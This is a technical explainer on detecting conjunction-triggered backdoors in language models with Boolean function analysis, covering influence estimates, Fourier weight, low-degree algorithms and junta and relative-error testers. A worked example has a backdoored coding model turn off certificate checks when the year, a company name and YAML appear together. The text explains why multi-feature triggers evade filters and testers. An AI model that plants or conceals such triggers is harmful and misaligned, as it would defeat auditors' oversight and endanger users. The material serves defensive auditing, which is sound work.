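# Detecting conjunction-triggered backdoors with Boolean function analysis

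## Backdoors that need several features at once, and the terms used to analyse them

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model to appear only on inputs that meet a secret condition, called the trigger. An input that meets the condition is a triggered input. On all other inputs the model behaves like one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Some triggers require several things to be present in the input at once. Boolean function analysis, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies functions of yes/no inputs, looks well suited to finding these triggers because they are themselves simple functions of yes/no inputs.

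Suppose an attacker has tampered with a language model that writes code. When a prompt states that the year is 2027, mentions Norvane (an invented company), and asks for a file in YAML, a common text format for software settings, the model writes a file that turns off certificate checks, which a program uses to confirm which server it is connected to. If any one of the three conditions is missing, the model writes a safe file. This backdoor has a conjunction trigger, which requires k features to hold at once (a logical AND). Here k is 3. A feature is any yes/no property of the input, written 1 if present and 0 if absent.

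Most published backdoors are simpler. In the worked example of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. A fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and have a target answer that agrees with the user, so the model learns to agree whenever the phrase appears. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts that produce the planted behaviour, is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts the model answers correctly, is unchanged at about 0.88. An auditor would have to guess the phrase to find it by testing.

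Backdoors in neural networks predate today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) begins its history with Geigel, who hid one in a network's weights in 2013. Most later work on language models cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained "sleeper agents", models whose harmful behaviour depended on a sign of deployment such as a stated year. They then tried to train the behaviour away, but it survived (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, *LoRAScan*, 2026). Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, report that it persisted through further training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training could also teach the model to hide its trigger better. An auditor therefore cannot assume that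 routine safety training has removed a backdoor.

### Why an attacker would want a conjunction

Each part of the Norvane trigger looks harmless alone. People commonly state the year, name companies and ask for YAML files, so a filter for odd strings wouldn't flag any of these parts. The parts also rarely appear together by chance. The firing rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution is triggered. If one prompt in 50 states the trigger's year, one in 2,000 names Norvane and one in 100 asks for YAML, and the three are independent, the firing rate is one in 10 million.

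In practice the features would not be independent, which helps the attacker. If an engineer at Norvane in 2027 uses a tool that writes the date and the company name into every prompt, two of the features are always present, and each request for YAML sets off the backdoor. A firing rate therefore means little unless the set of inputs it covers is specified.

A single-word trigger has to be a rare word, but a conjunction can use everyday words. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) chose "dormant" after counting words in three large collections of chats, where "the" appears in more than nine out of ten conversations. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used pairs such as "instantly" and "frankly", placing the two words in different parts of the prompt so that neither part looked very strange.

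In practice, adding trigger words reduces accidental firings by less than expected from the multiplication above. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) ran backdoored models on 5,000 general-purpose queries and counted accidental firings. Across three models, one-word triggers fired on 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of the queries, two-word triggers on 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, and three-word triggers on 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. If two words each had a one per cent firing rate and were independent, a trigger requiring both would fire on 0.01 per cent. The words may tend to occur together, or the models may have learned the AND only roughly; the rates alone cannot separate these explanations. Beyond three words the rate is 0.1 per cent, or five queries in 5,000, which is too few for small differences to be meaningful.

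A conjunction makes a backdoor harder for an auditor to find by search. If the auditor tests the features one at a time, the model produces only files without flaws. Among 1,000 candidate features there are about 166 million sets of three, and testing every set at ten prompts a second, with one set per prompt, would take more than six months.

### From prompts to strings of zeros and ones

To use Boolean methods, an auditor must choose n candidate features, a background prompt in which to switch them on and off, and a yes/no check on the output. Each string of n bits then stands for one prompt, and the model and the check together define a Boolean function f that maps each string to yes or no.

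Researchers already explain model outputs this way. *SPEX* (2025) uses the words of a given text as the features. The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words, so n = 6. A 0 means that a mask replaces the word in that position, and the model's output becomes a function of the 64 possible masking patterns. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) instead use a template in which each slot holds one of two options, such as "cat" or "dog". Swapping options keeps the prompt readable, which matters for a model that might react oddly to gaps.

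For the Norvane backdoor, the background could be a request for a web service settings file. One bit sets the year to 2027 or another year, one sets the firm to Norvane or another firm, one sets the format to YAML or another format, and the remaining bits set details unrelated to the trigger. The check is whether the file turns off certificate verification. Since language models usually pick their words partly at random, the auditor should also fix the sampling settings, or repeat each prompt and take the majority result. Otherwise f may give different values for the same input. Boix-Adsera and Tessler avoid this problem by recording the log-odds of one answer against another, a real number that they read directly from the model's output probabilities. Fourier methods also work on real-valued functions.

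Features can be meanings as well as words. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to slant towards economic redistribution only when the prompt both claims a connection to the federal government and asks for a policy position. An auditor who can see inside the model might also use internal features, such as those found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) into many separate components. Some of these components respond to a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a component that looks highly selective for the trigger may be responding to the trigger text, or may instead be tracking an output the model is already set to produce or some other state that occurs alongside the trigger. Only a component that responds to the text can stand in for an input feature.

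### What the encoding can miss

If the list lacks one of the trigger's features, the result of the audit depends on the background prompt. If every prompt asks for JSON, the Norvane function is constant and no number of queries will reveal the trigger. If every prompt asks for YAML, the auditor finds an AND of year and company, which is correct for that background but omits the file type. If the file type varies and nobody records it, the model seems to misbehave inconsistently on prompts that contain both the year and the company.

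An auditor can easily leave out a feature that the trigger depends on. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) builds a trigger that requires the prompt to start with "cf" and to reach a certain length. A list of words would not include the length condition. Each word the auditor adds also lengthens the prompt, so near the threshold an unrelated word can activate the backdoor and look like part of the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* describes conditions even less like a list of words, such as who is speaking, strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. No choice of prompt features will cover fine-tuning, because it is not a property of any prompt.

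Bits that record only presence also lose word order, so "Norvane" before "2027" and "2027" before "Norvane" become the same bit string. One way to fix this is to make position part of the feature, as Huang and colleagues in effect do. Their backdoor should activate when each key is in its own field, but not when the two keys are swapped. However, 1,000 words in ten positions make 10,000 features, and the standard formulas require features that can vary independently. These can't, because each position holds only one word at a time.

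The hardest case is when the bad output is unknown, because without a check for it there is no f to analyse. Haselhorst and colleagues replace the check with a strangeness score, which measures how far a model's activations depart from those of a reference model trained to match it on ordinary prompts. The score is graded, and prompts containing only part of the trigger can raise it. One of their backdoors fires when the user professes an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely discussed Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts professing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor can treat such a score as a real-valued f, but someone still has to read the highest-scoring prompts and decide what, if anything, is wrong.

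### Who chooses the inputs

How much an auditor can learn about f depends on the kind of access. With example access, the auditor sees inputs that someone else has drawn and the model's outputs on them. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) formally describes this access as an oracle that takes no request and returns a random input x with its label f(x). Reading a coding assistant's logs is example access. At the firing rate of one in 10 million, a million log entries would probably contain no triggered prompt.

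Query access lets the auditor choose inputs and see outputs, as any paying user of a model can. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, which are available to anyone who downloads an open model.

### Influence, Fourier coefficients and juntas

The influence of a feature is the probability that flipping it on a random input changes the output. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012), a set of workshop lecture notes, calls a feature pivotal for an input when flipping it changes the output, so influence is the fraction of inputs on which the feature is pivotal. Unless stated otherwise, random inputs are uniform, meaning that each feature is present with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. Real prompts are distributed very differently, but an auditor with query access can create uniform inputs.

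Fourier analysis needs a change of notation. Write an absent feature as +1 and a present one as −1, and write a normal output as +1 and the planted behaviour as −1. The signs look backwards, but they make the algebra clean. Any function of n such inputs then has exactly one expression as a sum

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x),

where S runs over all sets of features and χ_S(x) is the product of the features in S (for the empty set the product is 1). This is the Fourier expansion. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient on S, and it equals the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over uniform inputs, in other words the correlation between the function and that product. For a function with outputs ±1 the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, a fact known as Parseval's theorem.

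The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. The Fourier weight at degree d is the sum of the squared coefficients over sets of exactly d features. A low-degree test checks whether f disagrees on only a few inputs with some function whose weight lies only on small sets. The influence of feature i is the sum of the squared coefficients over all sets that contain i. This is a special case of the formula that Tal and Yuan (2026) use for groups of features in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*.

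A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its n features, in any way. Every conjunction of k features is a k-junta, and so are many other rules, such as one that fires when an odd number of the k features are present. A standard junta tester, as Tal and Yuan define it, accepts every k-junta with probability at least 2/3 and, with the same probability, rejects every function that differs from all k-juntas on at least a fraction ε of inputs. Such a tester can't serve as a backdoor detector, because it accepts sound models as well as backdoored ones. If the planted behaviour never appears, f is constant, and a constant function is also a k-junta.

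### A two-feature AND by hand

Suppose the background prompt always asks for YAML, so that only the year (x₁) and the company (x₂) vary. Each of the four inputs has probability 1/4.

| Year 2027 | Norvane | x₁ | x₂ | f | f·x₁ | f·x₂ | f·x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| yes | no | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| no | yes | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
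| yes | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The averages in the bottom row are the four Fourier coefficients, which gives

f(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)x₁ + (1/2)x₂ − (1/2)x₁x₂.

O'Donnell's textbook (2021) calls this function max₂ and uses it as a running example. Its squared coefficients are 1/4 each and add up to 1, as they should. The weight is 1/4 at degree 0, 1/2 at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 2. Some papers write the output as 1 when the backdoor fires and 0 otherwise. Every coefficient except the constant one is then half as large and has the opposite sign.

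Flipping the year changes the output only if the prompt names Norvane, which happens half the time, so the year's influence is 1/2. By symmetry, the company's influence is also 1/2. The Fourier calculation gives the same value, since the sets containing x₁ are {1} and {1,2}, and each contributes 1/4. If the file type also varies, the firing rate drops from 1/4 to 1/8, and each influence drops to 1/4, because flipping one feature changes the output only when both of the others are present.

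Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested an ordinary model with no planted trigger, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it lists of ten animals, with two possible animals per slot, and asked whether it preferred the number 5 or 7. They ran all 1,024 lists for each of 16 random draws of animals and computed every coefficient. On average, single slots accounted for 87.3 per cent of the variance in the log-odds, and pairs brought the total to 96.8 per cent. In the two-feature AND, by contrast, the pair accounts for a third of the variance (1/4 out of 3/4). The comparison is loose, because even additive log-odds can produce higher-degree terms when they are converted to a yes-or-no answer. Still, it suggests that the effects of harmless prompt details mostly add up, with little interaction.

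In language models, when a group of features has a large coefficient, smaller groups inside it usually have large ones too, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) relies on this pattern. The AND fits the pattern, since the pair's coefficient is −1/2 and each single feature's is 1/2. A trigger that fired when exactly one of the two features was present would not fit, because all its weight would be on the pair.

### Five tasks that are easy to confuse

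"Detecting a backdoor" can mean several different things, and a method that does one of them may do nothing for the rest.

| Task | Success in the Norvane case |
|---|---|
| Telling that a model is backdoored | A correct verdict on the whole model, with or without a reason |
| Finding one triggered input | A single prompt that produces the unsafe file |
| Recovering the rule | "2027 and Norvane and YAML", with nothing missing and nothing extra |
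| Flagging triggered inputs at run time | The system stops a triggered prompt before the model answers |
| Removing the behaviour | All three features together yield a sound file |

Recovering the rule is the strongest result for an investigator, because anyone who has the rule can write triggered inputs at will. Finding the rule from a triggered prompt takes work, because a 300-word prompt also contains hundreds of features that play no part in the rule. An investigator may reach a verdict on the whole model without finding any triggered input. The strangeness score of Haselhorst and colleagues ranks suspicious prompts, and they distinguish this ranking from a trigger.

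A monitor can flag triggered prompts at run time without identifying the trigger. Obidov and colleagues monitor adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model to specialise it, and report that their method rejects 98.49 per cent of malicious prompts without altering the adapter. The method needs no examples of the trigger, but it can't flag anything until somebody sends a triggered prompt. They contrast it with an earlier tool that judges an adapter as a whole, leaving the owner to discard it or find another remedy.

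A model's owner can try to remove backdoors with even less knowledge. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three random words, then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others. If removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones, an owner could plant a backdoor and then remove it to clean the model of backdoors whose triggers nobody has found.

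## What influence estimates and low-degree tests can see

An auditor who estimates influences or Fourier coefficients can tell a backdoored model from a clean one only if the trigger changes them enough to detect. For a conjunction, a short exact formula gives the size of the change. The change is tiny when the features are rare, and most of it is in the Fourier coefficient of the largest set of features, which low-degree methods do not measure.

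### How a conjunction's signal spreads over degrees

If a trigger consists of k features, each present independently with probability p, then all k are present with probability p^k, which is the firing rate. Flipping one feature changes the output only if the other k − 1 are present, so each feature has influence p^(k−1). With p = 0.01 and k = 3, the firing rate is one in a million and each feature's influence is one in 10,000.

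The Fourier weight takes a little more work, because the products χ_S are uncorrelated with one another only when every feature is present half the time. The standard repair, which *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) sets out, is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. For a feature x_i with value 1 or 0, this gives

φ_i = (x_i − p)/σ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)).

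Products of the φ_i then take the place of the products χ_S. It also helps to write the output as 1 when the backdoor fires and 0 otherwise, because the squared coefficients then add up to the firing rate. The AND of k features is simply x₁x₂…x_k, and since x_i = p + σφ_i,

f = (p + σφ₁)(p + σφ₂)…(p + σφ_k).

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each set of trigger features. A set of size j has the coefficient p^(k−j)·σ^j, whose square is p^k · p^(k−j)(1 − p)^j. There are C(k, j) sets of that size, so

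weight at degree j = p^k · C(k, j)(1 − p)^j p^(k−j).

The factor after p^k is the binomial probability of exactly j successes in k independent trials, each with success probability 1 − p. The firing rate therefore sets the total weight, and the binomial distribution spreads it over the degrees, with an average degree of k(1 − p). Rarer features shift the weight to higher degrees, as the figures for a three-feature trigger show.

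| | p = 1/2 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Influence of each feature | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of weight at degree 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Share at degree 1 | 37.5% | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| Share at degree 2 | 37.5% | 24.3% | 2.94% |
| Share at degree 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% | 97.03% |

At p = 0.01, degrees 0 and 1 together hold about 0.03 per cent of the weight. Adding features has a similar effect to making them rarer. With p = 1/2 and k = 10, the trigger fires on one input in 1,024, and degrees 0 to 2 hold (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024 of the weight, or about 5.5 per cent.

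These shares depend on writing the output as 1 and 0. In the ±1 notation, every weight above degree 0 is four times as large, and the empty set holds the rest of the total of 1. For three features at p = 0.01, that is 99.9996 per cent. Both descriptions are correct. The backdoor's part of the function is at degree 3, but the model nearly always behaves normally, so the function as a whole has almost all its weight at degree 0 and looks constant to a method that analyses all of it.

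When the features have different probabilities, each feature's influence equals the firing rate divided by that feature's probability, so ranking by influence puts the rarest part of a conjunction first. In the Norvane example, the company is the rarest of the three features and has an influence of one in 5,000, compared with one in 100,000 for YAML and one in 200,000 for the year. About 97 per cent of the weight is again on all three features together.

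### Estimating influence by flipping features

To estimate a feature's influence, an auditor draws ordinary prompts, runs the model on each one with and without the feature flipped, and records the fraction of prompts for which the output changes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,000 pairs of runs give an estimate within 0.01 of the true influence with 95 per cent confidence. That is far too coarse to distinguish a trigger feature with influence 0.0001 from an irrelevant feature with influence 0. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one change from such a trigger feature, the auditor needs about 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 queries, for each feature tested.

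The auditor also doesn't know which features matter, so they have to try them all. They can save queries by running each base prompt once and then flipping every feature in turn. One of these runs will activate the backdoor if the base prompt already contains at least two of the three trigger features, which happens about three times in 10,000. A 95 per cent chance of success requires about 10,000 base prompts, or about 10 million queries with 1,000 candidate features.

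Random guessing takes fewer queries than flipping features unless the list of candidates is short. If one random prompt in a million fires the backdoor, about 3 million prompts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one firing. Flipping needs about 1 million queries with 100 candidates, and the two methods break even at about 300 candidates, which is k/p. Flipping also gives more information, because a change caused by a flip immediately identifies one feature of the trigger, whereas any feature in a random prompt that fires could be part of the trigger.

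Flipping has an advantage only because it produces unusual prompts. A rare feature is nearly always absent, so flipping it nearly always adds it, and only two other trigger features, instead of all three, must be present by chance. Some definitions of influence lose this advantage. *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* (Blais, 2009) redraws a feature from its ordinary distribution instead of flipping it, and a redrawn rare feature usually stays absent. The chance that redrawing one trigger feature changes the output is 2(1 − p)p^k, about two in a million. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) also redraws, which makes influence equal to twice the sum of the squared coefficients over sets containing the feature. *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) multiplies the flip probability by 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 for uniform inputs and about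 1/25 at p = 0.01. An auditor who takes a detection threshold from one paper and an estimator from another could be wrong by a factor of 50.

An auditor with only example access can't flip features, but can still estimate influence if the function is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never switches the backdoor off. For monotone functions, *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube* gives a formula for a feature's influence in terms of its degree-1 coefficient. To estimate the influence from logs, the auditor takes the firing rate among prompts that contain the feature and subtracts the rate among prompts that lack it. For a feature in the conjunction, the rate is p^(k−1) with the feature and zero without it, so the influence is p^(k−1). The method works only if the logs contain firings, because otherwise the estimate is zero for every feature on the list.

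### The low-degree algorithm

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, proved that functions computed by circuits with a fixed number of layers have almost all their Fourier weight on small sets. They turned this into a learning method, now known as the low-degree algorithm, which works from random examples:

1. Collect uniform random inputs together with the function's outputs.
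2. For every set S of at most d features, average f(x)·χ_S(x) over the examples to estimate the coefficient on S.
3. Add up the estimated terms to get an approximation to f.
4. On a new input, predict whichever of the two outputs is nearer to that sum.

With 1,000 features and d = 2, step 2 covers 500,501 sets. If the inputs are independent but not uniform, the auditor can use the φ products instead.

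The original analysis needed on the order of n^d log n examples. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021) reduced the dependence on n to log n for a fixed degree and accuracy, and showed that log n is necessary. Two given features take the same value in all N examples with probability 2^(−N), and when they do, no learner can tell which of them the output follows. With log₂ n examples or fewer, this happens too often for a learner that must almost always succeed. For 1,000 features, log₂ n is only about 10, so the number of features is a small part of the difficulty.

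The accuracy requirement is a bigger obstacle. The algorithm guarantees a small squared error averaged over random inputs, and *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) states this kind of guarantee for functions with little weight above degree d. A rare conjunction satisfies this condition trivially, since its total weight across all degrees is only p^k. The hypothesis that the backdoor never fires has an error of one in a million, so the algorithm can return it and still meet the guarantee.

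Perfect estimates would not fix this. In a triggered prompt every trigger feature is present, so each φ_i equals (1 − p)/σ, and a set of size j contributes p^(k−j)σ^j · ((1 − p)/σ)^j, or p^(k−j)(1 − p)^j. Adding up the sets of size at most d gives the binomial probability of at most d successes, which is also the share of the weight at degrees up to d. The true value is 1, and the algorithm predicts a firing only when the sum exceeds 1/2. For three features at p = 0.01 and d = 1, the sum is 0.0003. For ten features at p = 1/2 and d = 2, it is 0.055. To pass 1/2 in the second case, the auditor would have to raise d to 5, and a list of 1,000 features has more than 8 trillion sets of size five.

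An auditor could still use the small coefficients by ignoring the prediction and ranking the features by their estimated coefficients, since a single trigger feature has a nonzero coefficient and an irrelevant one has a coefficient of zero. For a set of trigger features of any size, the ratio of the coefficient to the sampling error of its estimate is about √(N·p^k), the square root of the expected number of firings among N examples. To get a ratio of 5, the auditor needs about 25 firings, which takes about 25 million prompts when the firing rate is one in a million. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm is not restricted to low degree, because it uses chosen queries to find coefficients on sets of any size, but it finds only large coefficients.

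### Tests for low degree

Testing is less demanding than learning. Like the junta tester defined earlier, a property tester accepts functions that have a given property and rejects those that are ε-far from it, meaning that they differ from every function with the property on at least a fraction ε of inputs. It may accept or reject any other function.

The simplest relevant example is the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. It draws two uniform inputs, x and y, and builds a third, z, containing the features that appear in exactly one of them. With outputs written as 0 and 1, it checks whether f(z) = f(x) + f(y) modulo 2. Only the parities always pass. These are the functions that output 1 exactly when an odd number of features from some fixed set are present. About 1/ε repetitions are enough to reject a function that is ε-far from every parity.

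A model that never shows the planted behaviour corresponds to the constant 0, which is the parity of the empty set, so it passes the test. A model with a conjunction trigger can fail a round only if x, y or z contains the trigger. Each is a uniform input, so for a 20-feature trigger the chance of failing a round is at most 3/2^20, or about three in a million.

A generalisation of this test handles polynomials of degree d. It picks a random starting input and d + 1 random sets of features to flip, queries all 2^(d+1) combinations, and checks that the outputs add up to an even number. Degree here means degree modulo 2, which can differ greatly from Fourier degree. For example, a parity of 20 features has degree 1 modulo 2 but Fourier degree 20. For a conjunction of k features, both degrees equal k. If d = 2 and k = 20, a round makes eight queries and catches the backdoor with probability at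 most eight in a million.

Nisan and Szegedy proved that a Boolean function of Fourier degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) features, so a function of degree 2 depends on at most four. Low-degree functions are therefore a special class of juntas, and testers built for juntas can cover them. Conversely, a function of k features has degree at most k, as Bun (2022) notes in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*.

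### Junta testing and its query counts

Blais's junta test looks for relevant features and rejects if it finds more than k groups containing one. It starts by dividing the n features at random into groups. The proof calls for 10^20·k^9/ε^5 groups, far more than there are features on any realistic list, so in practice nearly every feature has a group to itself. The test then runs 12(k + 1)/ε rounds. In each round it

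- draws two independent inputs x and y;
- makes a hybrid that keeps x's values in the groups already found and takes y's values everywhere else;
- compares f on x with f on the hybrid, and if the outputs differ, searches for the group responsible.

The tester uses binary search. It changes half of the differing groups from x's values to y's values and checks the output to determine which half contains a change that matters. It then splits that half and repeats until one group is left. The tester removes that group from further rounds and rejects once it has found k + 1 groups.

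If f is ε-far from every k-junta, then for any k features, redrawing all the others changes the output with probability at least ε. Grouping the features reduces this probability by at most a factor of two, with high probability. Each new group therefore takes at most 2/ε rounds to find on average, and setting the number of rounds to six times the expected total limits the chance of running out to 1/6. The comparisons take up to 24(k + 1)/ε queries, and the searches add on the order of k log(k/ε) more. Blais proved that the test works for any distribution in which the features are independent, so an auditor can run it at p = 0.01 as well as at p = 1/2.

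Suppose the auditor uses the tester to look for a three-feature trigger by checking whether f is a 2-junta. The correct answer is no, since f depends on three features. With ε = 0.01, the comparisons take 7,200 queries. If the trigger fires on one input in a million, there is at least a 99.3 per cent chance that the comparisons find no difference and the tester accepts. This is consistent with the tester's guarantee, because f differs from a constant on one input in a million and a constant is a 2-junta. If the auditor sets ε to one in a million so that the guarantee applies, the query count rises to 72 million, which is 24 times the 3 million random prompts that would probably hit the trigger without the tester.

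Better algorithms will not close this gap. *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the known bounds. For constant ε, Blais's test uses order k log k queries, and Sağlam proved in 2018 that no classical test can use fewer, up to a constant factor. Classical tests that fix all their queries in advance need about k^(3/2). *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (Bao, Gao and Yao, 2026) proves that the optimum on a quantum computer is of order √(k/ε), but reaching it requires running the model itself on superpositions of prompts.

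None of these counts grows with n. This is possible because a tester never has to identify the features it finds. *Junta-Correlation is Testable* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2019) points out that identifying them does take more queries as n grows, simply because each answer gives limited information. An auditor needs at least 28 yes-or-no answers to pick out one set of three features from 1,000. This minimum is small compared with the millions of prompts needed to make the backdoor fire for the first time.

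A further problem is that a real model's behaviour is never an exact junta. Tolerant testers allow for this by accepting any function within some distance ε₁ of a k-junta and rejecting any function further away than a larger distance ε₂. For the best classical test that adapts its queries, the number of queries grows roughly like 2 to the power k^(1/3), according to Tal and Yuan. For tests that fix their queries in advance, the exponent is about √k. This tolerance is also unsuitable for auditing. If a model's normal behaviour is a junta and ε₁ is 0.01, the tester has to accept every backdoored version whose trigger fires on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs.

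### The limit: queries times firing rate

The same bound applies to the linearity test, the junta test and every other test whose queries look like ordinary inputs. Let g be a clean model's function and f the same function with a backdoor, so that the two differ only on triggered inputs. Suppose a test makes at most q queries and, when it runs on g, each query taken by itself has the same distribution as an ordinary input. Let r be the backdoor's firing rate on that distribution. Then the test gives different verdicts on f and g with probability at most q·r.

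To prove this, we run the test on both functions with the same random choices. Both runs make the same first query. If that query is not triggered, they get the same answer and make the same second query, even if the test adapts its queries to earlier answers. The same reasoning applies to later queries, so the runs can differ only after a triggered query. In the run on g, each query is triggered with probability r, so the chance that any of the q queries is triggered is at most q·r.

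The bound holds however the queries depend on one another, as long as each query on its own is an ordinary input. This is true of the linearity test, where the first two inputs determine the third, and of Blais's test, where the hybrids share features with x. At a firing rate of one in a million, a test with 10,000 queries changes its verdict with probability at most 1 per cent, and a test needs at least 500,000 queries to change its verdict half the time.

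Property testers have long had a mild form of this insensitivity. De and colleagues credit Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld with observing that any tester with uniformly distributed queries tolerates a small amount of noise. This is useful in most applications, where a few corrupted outputs should not change the result. But a rare backdoor also changes only a few outputs, so the tester can miss it for the same reason.

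Flipping a feature partly avoids the bound. A prompt with one rare feature deliberately added can trigger the backdoor with probability p^(k−1), so q such queries succeed with probability at most about q·p^(k−1). An auditor with query access can do much better by choosing prompts in which all the candidate features are common, which raises p.

Passing one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. *Efficient Quantum Algorithms for (Gapped) Group Testing and Junta Testing* (Ambainis, Belovs and colleagues, 2015) states that if a tester accepts a function with high probability, the function must be close to one that has the property. But an attacker who wants to pass ordinary evaluations has already made the backdoored model close to a clean one. The standard model in learning theory likewise requires only an approximately correct hypothesis because, as Servedio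 explains, an exact one could require seeing every possible input to rule out rare corner cases.

A test that ignores differences on an ε fraction of inputs can miss a long conjunction entirely. Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists*, note that on uniform inputs every conjunction either lies within ε of the constant 0 or depends on at most log₂(1/ε) features. At ε = 0.01, a conjunction of seven or more features is treated as nearly constant because it fires on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. This is one reason why testing whether a function is a conjunction takes only about 1/ε queries, whatever the value of n. Their own standard-model tester first estimates how often f equals 1, and accepts without further checks if the rate is at most ε/2. This shortcut is sensible for most computer scientists, but an auditor looking for backdoors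 needs to examine the rarely firing functions that it accepts.

### Measuring distance on other inputs

Distribution-free testing drops the assumption of uniform or independent features. The tester receives samples from an unknown distribution D, can also make queries, and measures the distance between two functions as the probability that they disagree on an input from D. If D is a company's real traffic, correlated features no longer invalidate the result. The auditor gains, however, only if triggered inputs make up a reasonable share of D. At Norvane, where the engineers' tool already supplies the year and the company name, suppose that one request in 20 asks for YAML. The backdoored model then differs from a constant on 5 per cent of inputs, and about 60 sampled prompts give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The same model is again almost indistinguishable from a clean one on traffic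 from the general public, where the firing rate might be one in 10 million.

Distribution-free testing increases the number of samples and queries more for some properties than for others. Testers for k-juntas still need only about k/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For conjunctions of any length, the number rises from about 1/ε to about n^(1/3), and lower bounds show that this growth is unavoidable. A conjunction of 500 features is nearly constant under uniform inputs, so the tester can ignore it, but it may fire half the time under a distribution that favours triggered inputs, and then the tester has to check its structure. If the auditor limits the trigger to k features, the dependence on n disappears again, because a tester by Bshouty handles any such subclass of k-juntas.

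Another way to keep a rare backdoor from being treated as negligible is to measure errors relative to the number of triggered inputs. In relative-error testing, the distance from f to g is the number of inputs on which they disagree divided by the number on which f fires. Any backdoor, however rare, is then at distance 1 from the constant function that never fires. The tester needs random triggered inputs as well as queries. Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* that without these inputs, it would take a very large number of queries to learn anything about a function that rarely fires.

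If D consisted only of triggered inputs, distribution-free testing would miss triggers that are too broad, so it would not have the same effect. For example, the guess "Norvane and YAML" leaves out the year. It agrees with the true Norvane trigger on every triggered prompt, so its distance under D is 0. But on uniform inputs it fires twice as often as the true trigger, so its relative distance is 1.

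Given triggered samples, checking that a trigger is a conjunction is cheap. The tester of Chen and colleagues rests on two facts, which are easiest to see with prompts:

- Take three triggered prompts and build a fourth that contains a feature when an odd number of the three contain it. All three contain the year, Norvane and YAML, and three is odd, so the fourth prompt contains them too and must fire.
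- Take two triggered prompts, choose a random subset of the features on which they differ, and flip those features in a third triggered prompt. Triggered prompts never differ on the trigger's own features, so the result must fire.

The tester repeats the first check about 1/ε times and the second a constant number of times, and rejects if any constructed prompt fails to activate the trigger. It never rejects a true conjunction. A trigger that fires when a prompt names either of two companies can fail the first check. If one prompt names only the first company, another only the second, and the last names both, each name appears twice, and the constructed prompt contains neither. The total number of prompts used is of order 1/ε, which is optimal. The tester assumes that the triggered samples are drawn uniformly from all triggered inputs, although it has been shown to work with a slightly imperfect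 source. Prompts collected from an incident probably share a template, so they could be much further from uniform than that.

Similar testers exist for broader kinds of trigger. Chen and colleagues test k-juntas at relative error with about k/ε samples and queries, compared with about 2^k/ε for the earlier method. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) extends the approach to ORs of several conjunctions, which would describe a model with more than one conjunction trigger. A trigger that fires when the weighted score of the features present is high enough is harder to test for. In the standard model, the number of queries needed does not depend on n, but at relative error it must grow at least roughly as log n.

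## Choosing prompts that make a rare conjunction fire

A conjunction of k features fires with probability p^k if each feature appears independently with probability p. An auditor with query access can choose p by deciding how often to include each candidate feature. Under independence, a trigger made of five features that each appear in 1 per cent of ordinary prompts fires on one ordinary prompt in 10 billion. If the auditor includes each feature independently with probability 0.8, the same trigger fires on 33 per cent of the auditor's prompts.

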